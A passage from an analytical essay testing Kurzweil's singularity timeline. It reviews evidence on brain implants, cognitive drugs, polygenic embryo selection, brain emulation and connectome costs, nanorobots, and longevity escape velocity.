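| 2055 | 80% | 48% |
| 2065 | 90% | 60% |
| 2075 | 95% | 71% |
| 2095 | 95% | 78% |

The new forecast gives a singularity a 50 percent chance of happening by about 2056, compared with 2045 in the original. The chance reaches 25 percent by about 2044 instead of 2039, and 75 percent by about 2082 instead of 2053, so the range between those dates grows from about 14 years to about 38. The chance that a singularity never happens rises from at most 5 percent to about 21 percent.

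Surprises can also bring the date forward, as the AI tests show. If 10 percentage points of probability are moved from the cases without an obstacle to an unexpected shortcut that saves ten years, the probability for 2035 goes back up from 5 to 9 percent. The later part of the forecast hardly changes, so the range widens further.

The size of the correction depends on what the forecaster has already allowed for. In the earlier example, four premises at 80 percent each gave joint arrival a 41 percent chance. Adding a fifth premise at 80 percent, that the list is missing no serious obstacle, lowers this to 33 percent. But if the 80 percent for the third premise already allows for bottlenecks nobody has thought of, the fifth premise would count them twice.

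## Enhancement through brain implants, drugs and genetic selection

The fourth premise of joint arrival is that human enhancement advances on the same timetable as machine intelligence. Kurzweil expects nanorobots to do most of the enhancing, but nobody has built any that could. Other methods already exist. Surgeons implant electrodes in patients' brains, healthy people take drugs to concentrate better, and a few companies rank embryos by their predicted intelligence. The results of these methods so far give some idea of how fast enhancement is improving.

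### How an implant turns brain activity into words

When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage pulse about a thousandth of a second long, which an electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can pick up. The usual research implant is the Utah array, a silicon chip that is smaller than a contact lens and has 64 to 96 needles. Surgeons press it into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In many paralysed people, this region still becomes active when they try to move or speak, although their muscles no longer respond.

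Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He received four arrays with 256 electrodes in 2023. Computers beside him turn his attempts to speak into text:

1. They sample the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filter out noise.
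2. They count the pulses and measure the strength of the signal in intervals of 10 to 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each English speech sound.
4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

The last step corrects many errors, because most strings of sounds do not make an English sentence. The signals also drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining the decoder in the background.

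The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, averaging 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2 percent of the words right. Free conversation was harder, and he rated 53 percent of his sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 13 percent, and rated 26 percent as mostly correct.

### Speed and accuracy in recent trials

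Speech decoders have become much more accurate since 2023 but hardly any faster. The first two rows of the table come from the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* and the third from Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). Each row describes one participant.

| Speech decoder | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First academic system, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
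| Second academic system, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, silent speech | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

People normally talk at about 150 words per minute. The last row is based on a claim that Elon Musk's company Neuralink posted on X, according to the news report *«Телепатия»* (2026), and the claim has not gone through scientific review. The participant had been training for only a week, so the error rate may fall.

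Neuralink's wireless implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot sews into the brain. About 85 percent of the threads in the first participant came loose, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. About 400 electrodes worked in the second participant. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's own posts, reports 21 participants in January 2026 and improved signals in most of the later ones.

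Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November Neuralink had more than 30 participants and said it had permission for its first pivotal trial. A company must complete such a trial before it can apply to sell a device. In its 2023 plans for investors, Neuralink expected to have 117 users by the end of 2026, according to *Neuralink statistics* on the fan site ElonX.

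Researchers measure the speed of cursor control in bits per second. A participant clicks on highlighted squares in a grid. With 196 squares, each correct click conveys about 7.6 bits, and mistakes lower the score. The man in Card's trial reached 2.9 bits per second, or one correct click about every 2.6 seconds. The best participant in a 2017 Stanford trial reached 3.7. Neuralink's first participant reached 9.51 a little over four months after his surgery in January 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, and a later one passed 10 in his first week. An able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10, by Neuralink's own figures.

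Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that none of the six participants in a trial had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels within a year. But the second version of the implant performed poorly because of a faulty cable, and the company paused its trials, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

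Paradromics, another American company, announced in September 2026 that its first long-term participant had used its implant to talk with her grandchildren by phone. The company's *Think Fast* advertises a rate of over 200 bits per second. That figure comes from tests in which sheep heard sequences of tones and a computer identified them from activity in the animals' auditory cortex. It measures how much information the device can carry, and no person has communicated at anything like that speed.

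Merge Labs has the most ambitious plans. It wants to reach billions of neurons with ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes, Inc. Russia reports. The company, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. A commercial product may be years or even decades away, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

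### How long implants last and why progress is slow

Brain implants last longer than many researchers had feared. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) describes a study that recorded from 20 Utah arrays in 14 people for up to 7.3 years. On average, 36 percent of the electrodes picked up individual neurons, and this share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. However, three arrays lost much of their signal within the first year.

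In the same study, decoding improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes. If that pattern continued, going from 1,000 electrodes to 2,000 would help only as much as going from 100 to 200. The arrays in the study had 96 electrodes each, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a device with a million.

The patients' illnesses are another limit. A woman with ALS used a different implant at home for seven years, until the disease had damaged her brain too much for the decoder to work, even though the hardware was still functioning.

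Researchers can use AI and stored recordings to improve a decoder, the software that interprets brain signals. Neuralink now trains its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' data, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Developing a new electrode takes much longer, because engineers must build it, surgeons must implant it, and doctors must watch the patients for years. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026), Tu found the safety evidence hard to compare because the groups are small and long-term follow-up is incomplete. A 2023 safety report on 14 participants in the BrainGate trials, a long-running academic programme, listed 68 device-related problems, mostly skin irritation, including six serious ones. A person who cannot speak may well accept such risks, but a healthy person has much less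 to gain from an implant.

### Whether implants have enhanced anyone

All these results involve restoring lost abilities. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reviews 15 studies of implants inside the cortex, covering 29 cases, and none of the patients had functional movement in their limbs. No implant has yet improved a healthy person's cognition, and the trials do not enrol healthy people. UNIAN reports that Neuralink plans to start enrolling them by 2030.

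The closest thing to cognitive enhancement comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied successful memories, then stimulated the region with a similar pattern. The patients' scores on a short-term memory test rose by about 37 percent. But the group was small. Epilepsy also often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a deficit.

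Musk expects implants to go far beyond normal abilities. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. In October 2026 he wrote that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as quoted in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

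### The limit of 10 bits per second

Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2025) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a faster connection wouldn't help because the brain has no more to send. A very good typist writes 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second. They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could already handle.

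By the same conversion, the speech decoder in Card's trial delivers about 5 bits per second and Neuralink's about 6. Neither is near the limit, so patients could still gain a lot from faster implants, though a healthy person who can already talk would gain almost nothing.

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) replied that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone catching a ball or walking over rough ground continually makes fine corrections without being aware of them. This is a good objection to the claim that the whole brain is slow. It gives less support to Musk's forecast, which is about communicating thoughts, because nobody has shown that unconscious corrections to balance contain thoughts a person would want to communicate.

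Another reply is that people who speak have to express their ideas one word at a time, while an implant might read a whole mental image directly from the visual cortex at once. No one knows whether people imagine scenes in enough detail for this to matter. An implant might also send information into the brain, but current speech implants only record from it, and people without implants already read text at several times 10 bits per second.

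Capable AI makes a fast output channel less important. If one spoken sentence can start a week of work by an AI agent, the person's speaking rate hardly limits how quickly the work gets done.

### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Stimulants such as methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that regulate attention and motivation. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined 47 trials and reported the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people normally differ.

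| Drug | Average effect | Largest effect on one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.43 (recall) |
| Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders | 0.12 | 0.28 (updating items in memory) |
| Dextroamphetamine | none detected | none detected |

An effect of 0.21 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. On an IQ scale that would be about 3 points, but most of the tests were narrow measures of memory and attention. The drug also wears off within hours.

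Better scores on such tests may not carry over to harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people one of the three drugs or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they chose items less systematically and found no more correct solutions.

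Too much dopamine impairs attention and memory, just as too little does, so larger doses are not a solution. People who already function well are often near the best dopamine level. Methylphenidate, which has the strongest result in the table, has been on sale since the 1950s.

The evidence for stimulating the brain through the scalp is weaker still. The most common method passes a steady current of one or two milliamperes between electrodes on the head, which makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. A meta-analysis by Horvath and colleagues (2015) found no reliable effect of a single session on the cognition of healthy adults. Dedoncker and colleagues (2016) found slightly faster responses, by about 0.1 standard deviations, when the current targeted the front of the brain. Grover and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results for alternating current, with small to moderate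 improvements across more than 100 studies. But the studies differ greatly in method, and few show whether the benefit lasts.

For comparison, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, and the gain seems to last for decades.

### What a polygenic score predicts

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists find them by comparing many people's DNA with their test scores or years of schooling. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries. For example, if a variant is associated with an extra 0.1 IQ points per copy, someone with two copies gets 0.2 points for it.

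Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can have a few cells from each embryo tested, then choose the embryo with the highest score for transfer. The score has to predict differences between siblings, which is harder than predicting differences between strangers. Parents with favourable variants may also provide a better education, so part of the score's success among strangers reflects the home, which would be the same for all of a couple's embryos. In 2019, Selzam and colleagues found that scores for intelligence and school achievement had effects about 60 percent larger between families than within them.

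### Choosing the best of ten embryos

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. Siblings' scores correlate at about 0.5, which leaves a standard deviation of about 10.6 points within a family. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

Gain in IQ points = *i* × 10.6 × √*v*

Here *v* is the share of the differences between siblings that the score explains, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of a group lies above the average. For a group of ten, *i* is 1.54.

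Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 1.1 million people and produced a score that explains 7 to 10 percent of the population's variation in cognitive performance. Effects are weaker within families, so 5 percent is a reasonable value for *v*. The gain from ten embryos is then a little over 3.6 points.

| Share of sibling differences explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
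| 2.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The last row reproduces the estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Shulman and Bostrom assumed that geneticists would eventually know nearly all the common variants that matter, which corresponds to a *v* of 50 percent. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting among ten embryos with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points. Today's published scores give about a third of the gain that Shulman and Bostrom calculated.

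Companies claim larger gains. In 2024, The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was promising couples more than six IQ points from the best of ten embryos. By the formula, Heliospect's score would have to explain about 14 percent of the IQ differences between siblings. A company with more data than the published studies might achieve that, but buyers have little independent evidence. By 2025, the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly selling intelligence scores for embryos for about $6,000 to $50,000.

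Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos after an IVF cycle, particularly if the woman is over 40. Not every transfer leads to a birth, and if the best of ten embryos fails, the second best has an expected advantage of 2.4 points at a *v* of 5 percent. The scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry, who are rare in the underlying studies.

All these gains are predictions, because researchers have not measured the intelligence of any group of children who were selected for it as embryos. The first known baby from an embryo chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, and that embryo was chosen for health.

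### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom also considered selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again. Each generation would take months instead of about 25 years. They estimated a gain of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds with ten embryos each, and up to 130 after ten rounds. With a *v* of 5 percent instead of 50, the same calculation gives about 20 and 40 points.

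Even these lower figures may be too high. Geneticists fit the scores to people within the normal range, and nobody can check whether the effects still add up in a person with far more favourable variants than anyone alive. Japanese researchers produced mouse pups from laboratory-made eggs in 2016, but by the end of 2025 nobody had reported a working human egg or sperm grown from ordinary stem cells. In the closest experiment that year, a team in Oregon put skin-cell nuclei into donated eggs and fertilized them. Only about 9 percent developed for six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

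Gene editing could in principle add favourable variants that neither parent has. The editing tool CRISPR finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it, and newer versions change single letters without cutting both strands. One change can prevent some inherited diseases, but raising intelligence would require many. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points and had an independent 1 percent chance of causing serious damage elsewhere, a hundred edits would add 20 points, with a 63 percent chance of serious damage at least once.

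The gain of 20 points also depends on geneticists knowing which variants to edit. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a study may identify a group without showing which variant causes the effect. This hardly matters for selection, because an embryo normally inherits the whole group, but editing the wrong variant achieves nothing. If only a quarter of the hundred edits change a variant that causes the effect, the gain falls to 5 points but the risk stays the same.

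Laws slow this route further. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. In the United States, Congress has used a budget clause since 2015 to stop regulators from considering applications for pregnancies with edited embryos.

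Embryo selection is much less restricted in the United States, where no federal law prevents parents from choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ. British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions, but The Guardian reported in 2025 that some British couples were requesting their embryos' genetic data from the clinic and sending it to Herasight to have the embryos ranked.

### Rates of improvement compared with computing

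*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. This is the only sustained doubling among these technologies. For polygenic scores, the table uses how much of the variation in years of schooling successive large studies explained.

| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
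|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, since the 1950s | from a few to hundreds | 7.4 years |
| Best cursor speed with an implant, 2017 to 2026 | 3.7 to about 10 bits per second | about 6 years |
| Fastest speech decoder, 2023 to 2026 | 78 to 75 words per minute | no increase |
| Polygenic score for schooling, 2013 to 2018 | 2 to about 12 percent | about 2 years |
| Polygenic score for schooling, 2018 to 2022 | about 12 to 14 percent | about 18 years |
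| Performance per dollar of graphics processors, 2006 to 2021 | about 60-fold | 2.5 years |

Polygenic scores improved as fast as computer chips for five years, while the studies behind them grew from about 100,000 people to 1.1 million. The next study included 3 million people but only slightly raised the share of variation between people that the scores explain. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the gain from genetic selection grows only with the square root of the share.

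The cursor figures come from different devices and slightly different tests, so the six-year estimate is rough. At that rate, reaching Musk's million bits per second would take about a century, even if human thought had no limit of its own.

A new method could speed up growth in the number of neurons recorded at once. Microscopes have followed about a million at once in mice, but the neurons carried added genes that made them glow when active, and scientists had replaced part of the skull with a window. If the older trend continues instead, the number of neurons recorded at once will grow about sixfold between 2026 and 2045. If decoding improves only with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, this growth would help about as much as going from 100 electrodes to 600 does today.

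## Brain emulation, nanorobots and life extension

Electrode implants and genetic selection are improving far too slowly to produce the million-fold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil expects by 2045. He relies instead on nanorobots small enough to travel through blood vessels, which would link people's brains to remote computers, and on medicine that keeps people alive until then. Brain emulation would go further by running a mind on a computer. These technologies could bring larger gains than any other form of human enhancement, but none has yet done so for anyone.

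### Scanning, interpreting and simulating a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that it behaves as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the work into three tasks:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one under a microscope.
2. **Interpreting.** Software traces every neuron through the images, finds its synapses (the junctions where neurons pass on signals) and estimates how it responds to them.
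3. **Simulating.** A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so emulation would copy a person instead of improving one. The copy might run faster than a brain or survive as a backup, but whether it would be the same person is a philosophical question.

The plan requires engineers to know only the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, not how the brain produces intelligence. Similarly, a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing how its processor works, without knowing anything about the games.

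Brain emulation works only if there is a level of detail below which the specifics stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer has such a level because its logic does not depend on the exact electric currents in its circuits. Predicting the large eddies in a turbulent fluid, however, requires following the small ones, and if brains are similar, emulation is infeasible. Most experts at a 2007 workshop guessed that an emulation would need to model a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them. They agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

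Of the three tasks, simulation is the furthest along. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. But the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses.

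Schons estimates that a human brain made of very simple model neurons would need about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second, which is also Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for an uploaded person. Large AI data centres already exceed that, although moving data between thousands of chips would slow the simulation. Researchers' biggest shortage is data to put into the model.

### From a fly to a mouse to a person

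A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that software did most of the tracing, but people then spent 33 person-years correcting it. In September 2026, another team published a map of a male fly that also includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. This map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

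Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. According to the Allen Institute, the MICrONS project spent seven years on one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and published the result in April 2025. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the sample. It is about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain and has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain, but ten times as many synapses. People have corrected only a small fraction of the tracing. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully checked.

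The table multiplies the number of neurons in each brain by several possible prices for mapping one neuron.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Increase over the previous column | – | 500-fold | 1,230-fold |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $10 | $1.4 million | $700 million | $860 billion |
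| Cost at $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Cost at 1 cent | $1,400 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons puts the price of correcting the tracing of one at about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and correcting the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, over up to 17 years.

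Schons now thinks that a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human correction work about 80-fold. Another is expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue up to twenty times, so ordinary light microscopes can image synapses. Researchers can also make neurons produce distinct combinations of proteins, which show up as colours and make the cells easier to tell apart. They have already imaged entire mouse brains with expansion microscopy, but at a lower resolution, and nobody has yet produced a connectome of one.

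The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 1986. By 2024 the price had fallen to $100, halving about every five years. At that rate it would reach $1 around 2058. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030, which would require the price to halve every 11 months. The price of genome sequencing fell even faster for a few years, so the projection could come true, but only if the price per neuron falls much faster than it has over the last four decades.

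Storage is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods would reduce this up to 128-fold, to between 16 and 22 million terabytes.

Schons's optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50. He calculates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his forecast assumes that prices will fall further. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

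Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. It would behave like a person but not like anyone in particular. Kurzweil expected that individual people could be uploaded by about 2040. Even Schons, an optimist in the field, expects this less ambitious achievement several years after that.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome alone is not enough to emulate a nervous system. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years and still have no convincing emulation of the animal.

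A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Mineault lists some of the missing information, such as how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how much input makes a given neuron fire. Ordinary electron microscope images also reveal little about which signalling chemicals a neuron uses or which receptors respond to them. Other chemicals spread through the tissue and change how whole circuits behave, and learning alters the connections.

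Researchers can estimate some of these values by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches. But nobody has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best results are about 80 percent of the brain in a young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Microscopes that follow a million mouse neurons at once read each neuron only about 20 times per second. Schons calculates that a full recording would need 200 readings per second from each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, which is 700 times as much data. A human brain would need 1,230 times as much data as the full mouse recording.

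Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult, partly because light does not reach deep into living tissue. Dead tissue avoids this problem because a laboratory can slice and stain it and spend years imaging it. They therefore propose studying worms, flies and fish until researchers can predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, then using the same rules for larger brains, though nobody knows whether the rules will apply to them.

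Emulating an individual person would be harder still. Fly brains are so alike that researchers can fill gaps in one fly's data with measurements from others. Learning shapes much more of the human cortex, and the details that differ between people presumably include the memories an upload is supposed to preserve.

### Claims to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026, the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly looking for food and grooming itself next to an animated brain. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, in the newsletter preservinghope, explains how the system worked. Dust or sugar in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's connectome. The model ran for 15 milliseconds, then the software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and converted it into commands such as "walk forward"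 or "groom". A separate model of the body, already trained to walk and groom, carried out the commands.

A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script with the rules "if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk" would have produced much the same video. Eon disclosed most of this in its technical description, but far fewer people read that than saw the announcement.

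In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected the worm's connectome to a fly's virtual body through a neural network trained to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Reviewers pointed out that the worm's circuits produce rhythms, which might have helped, and asked for a comparison with a randomly wired network. Even so, the result shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of an emulated brain when a trainable network connects the brain to the body.

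The male fly's connectome prompted a similar wave of videos in September, including one of a fly playing the video game *Beat Saber*. The video's creator said the system had been trained on a single song and could not play others. The new map includes the nerve cord that Eon lacked, so a more genuine test is now possible.

Kurzweil also expects that by the end of this decade, people's messages, photographs and videos will be enough to create digital replicas with their memories and personality, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Zanichelli and colleagues would call these replicas simulations, not emulations. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out.

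A good test of an emulation is therefore whether it knows something that only the original brain had learned. If researchers taught a mouse a maze, scanned its brain, and found that the emulated mouse knew the way, uploading would be within reach. This would have to happen by the early 2030s for Kurzweil's schedule to hold. The official American brain-mapping programme hopes only to be ready to map a whole mouse brain by then.

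### What Kurzweil's nanorobots would have to do

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to enter the brain through the capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, in the 2030s. They would link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. People could then think with far more processing power than a skull can hold. He has not published a design that engineers could test, but anatomy and physics put some limits on any such design.

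Brain capillaries are about 5 to 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, and red blood cells often have to bend to get through. A nanorobot would have to be smaller than these cells or equally flexible. To leave the bloodstream, it would also have to cross the blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed layer of cells that keeps out most large molecules. The gaps between brain cells beyond the barrier are mostly less than a tenth of a micrometre wide, so David Linden argued that nanorobots would have no room to move there. They might instead stay in the capillaries, since most neurons are within about 20 micrometres of one.

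The neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each had its own robot, and the robots together could safely release one watt of heat, a twentieth of what the brain produces, each robot would have about 60 trillionths of a watt. At the efficiency of an Nvidia H100 chip, that is enough for about 90 simple calculations per second, with nothing left for sensing or sending signals. A link with a tenth as many robots would give each one ten times the power, but nobody knows how many a useful link would need.

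If each of the 16 billion robots reported 200 times per second whether its neuron had fired, together they would send 3.2 trillion bits per second. A robot a few micrometres long would also be a very poor antenna for radio waves that can pass through the head. Light and ultrasound work better at this size, but tissue scatters light and the skull weakens ultrasound, so the robots would probably need relay stations inside the head.

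**Safety.** If just one robot in a million got stuck in a capillary, 16,000 capillaries would be blocked. The immune system attacks foreign particles, and doctors would need a way to remove robots that fail.

### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Billions of robots per person would also have to be made cheaply. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed doing this with "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where they are needed. Because assemblers could also build more assemblers, a few would soon become trillions. Kurzweil adopted much of this vision.

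Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said an assembler would have to hold every atom around a reaction site to control the reaction, but its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because atoms would often stay bonded to them. Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material, so the idea depended on self-replication.

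Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by bringing the right pieces together. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of things found in living bodies, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his assemblers would use mechanical arms to position molecules without a solvent, rather than imitate biology.

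Drexler and Smalley were each partly right. Smalley's objection rules out an assembler that grips every atom separately, but he did not prove that all other designs must fail. In 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom, roughly the kind of operation Drexler had in mind. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build things, but not that they can build what Drexler proposed. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such systems, and recommended experiments. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the twenty years since.

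The dispute matters less to Kurzweil's timetable than it once seemed to, because chip factories can already make very small devices in large numbers. In 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented swimming robots that measure about 200 by 300 micrometres and cost about a cent each. Each robot has a computer, sensors and solar cells. But they are still about forty times too wide for a capillary. Each uses about 75 billionths of a watt, so sixteen billion would use 1,200 watts, sixty times as much as the brain.

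### What medical nanodevices can do now

The nanodevices doctors use today are tiny packages for drugs. Fat bubbles have carried a cancer drug since 1995, and similar particles about a tenth of a micrometre across delivered the genetic material in some Covid vaccines. These particles have no motor or computer, so blood flow and their own chemistry determine where they go. Stefan Wilhelm and colleagues found in 2016 that in animal studies of cancer treatments, typically 0.7 percent of the injected particles reached the tumour.

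Two experiments from 2025 come closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. A group at MIT attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier to an inflamed spot, where they stimulated nearby neurons using power from infrared light shone from outside the head. This solves part of the delivery problem, though the devices did not record anything. A Cornell-led team built an implant that recorded brain signals in mice and transmitted them using light for over a year. It was about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, so the researchers had to insert it directly into the brain.

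No device yet combines the size of the first with the abilities of the second. To keep to Kurzweil's timetable, researchers would need to show by about 2030 that thousands of injected devices can report the firing of single neurons in a living animal for months without harming it. Human trials would follow. Neuralink, which uses much simpler technology, took eight years from its founding to its first trial participant.

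### The arithmetic of longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so life extension matters to him personally. *Longevity escape velocity* is the point at which a year of research adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy. Anyone who reached it could expect their remaining years to keep increasing, although accidents would still kill some people. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularized the idea in 2004. Kurzweil expects people who look after themselves diligently to reach escape velocity around 2030.

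A life table gives the share of people who die at each age and, from that, the average number of years a person of each age has left. In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If that risk is 1.5 percent a year at 65, which is close to the American figure, remaining life expectancy is 18.4 years at 65 and 17.7 years at 66. It falls by only 0.7 years because the average at 66 excludes people who died at 65.

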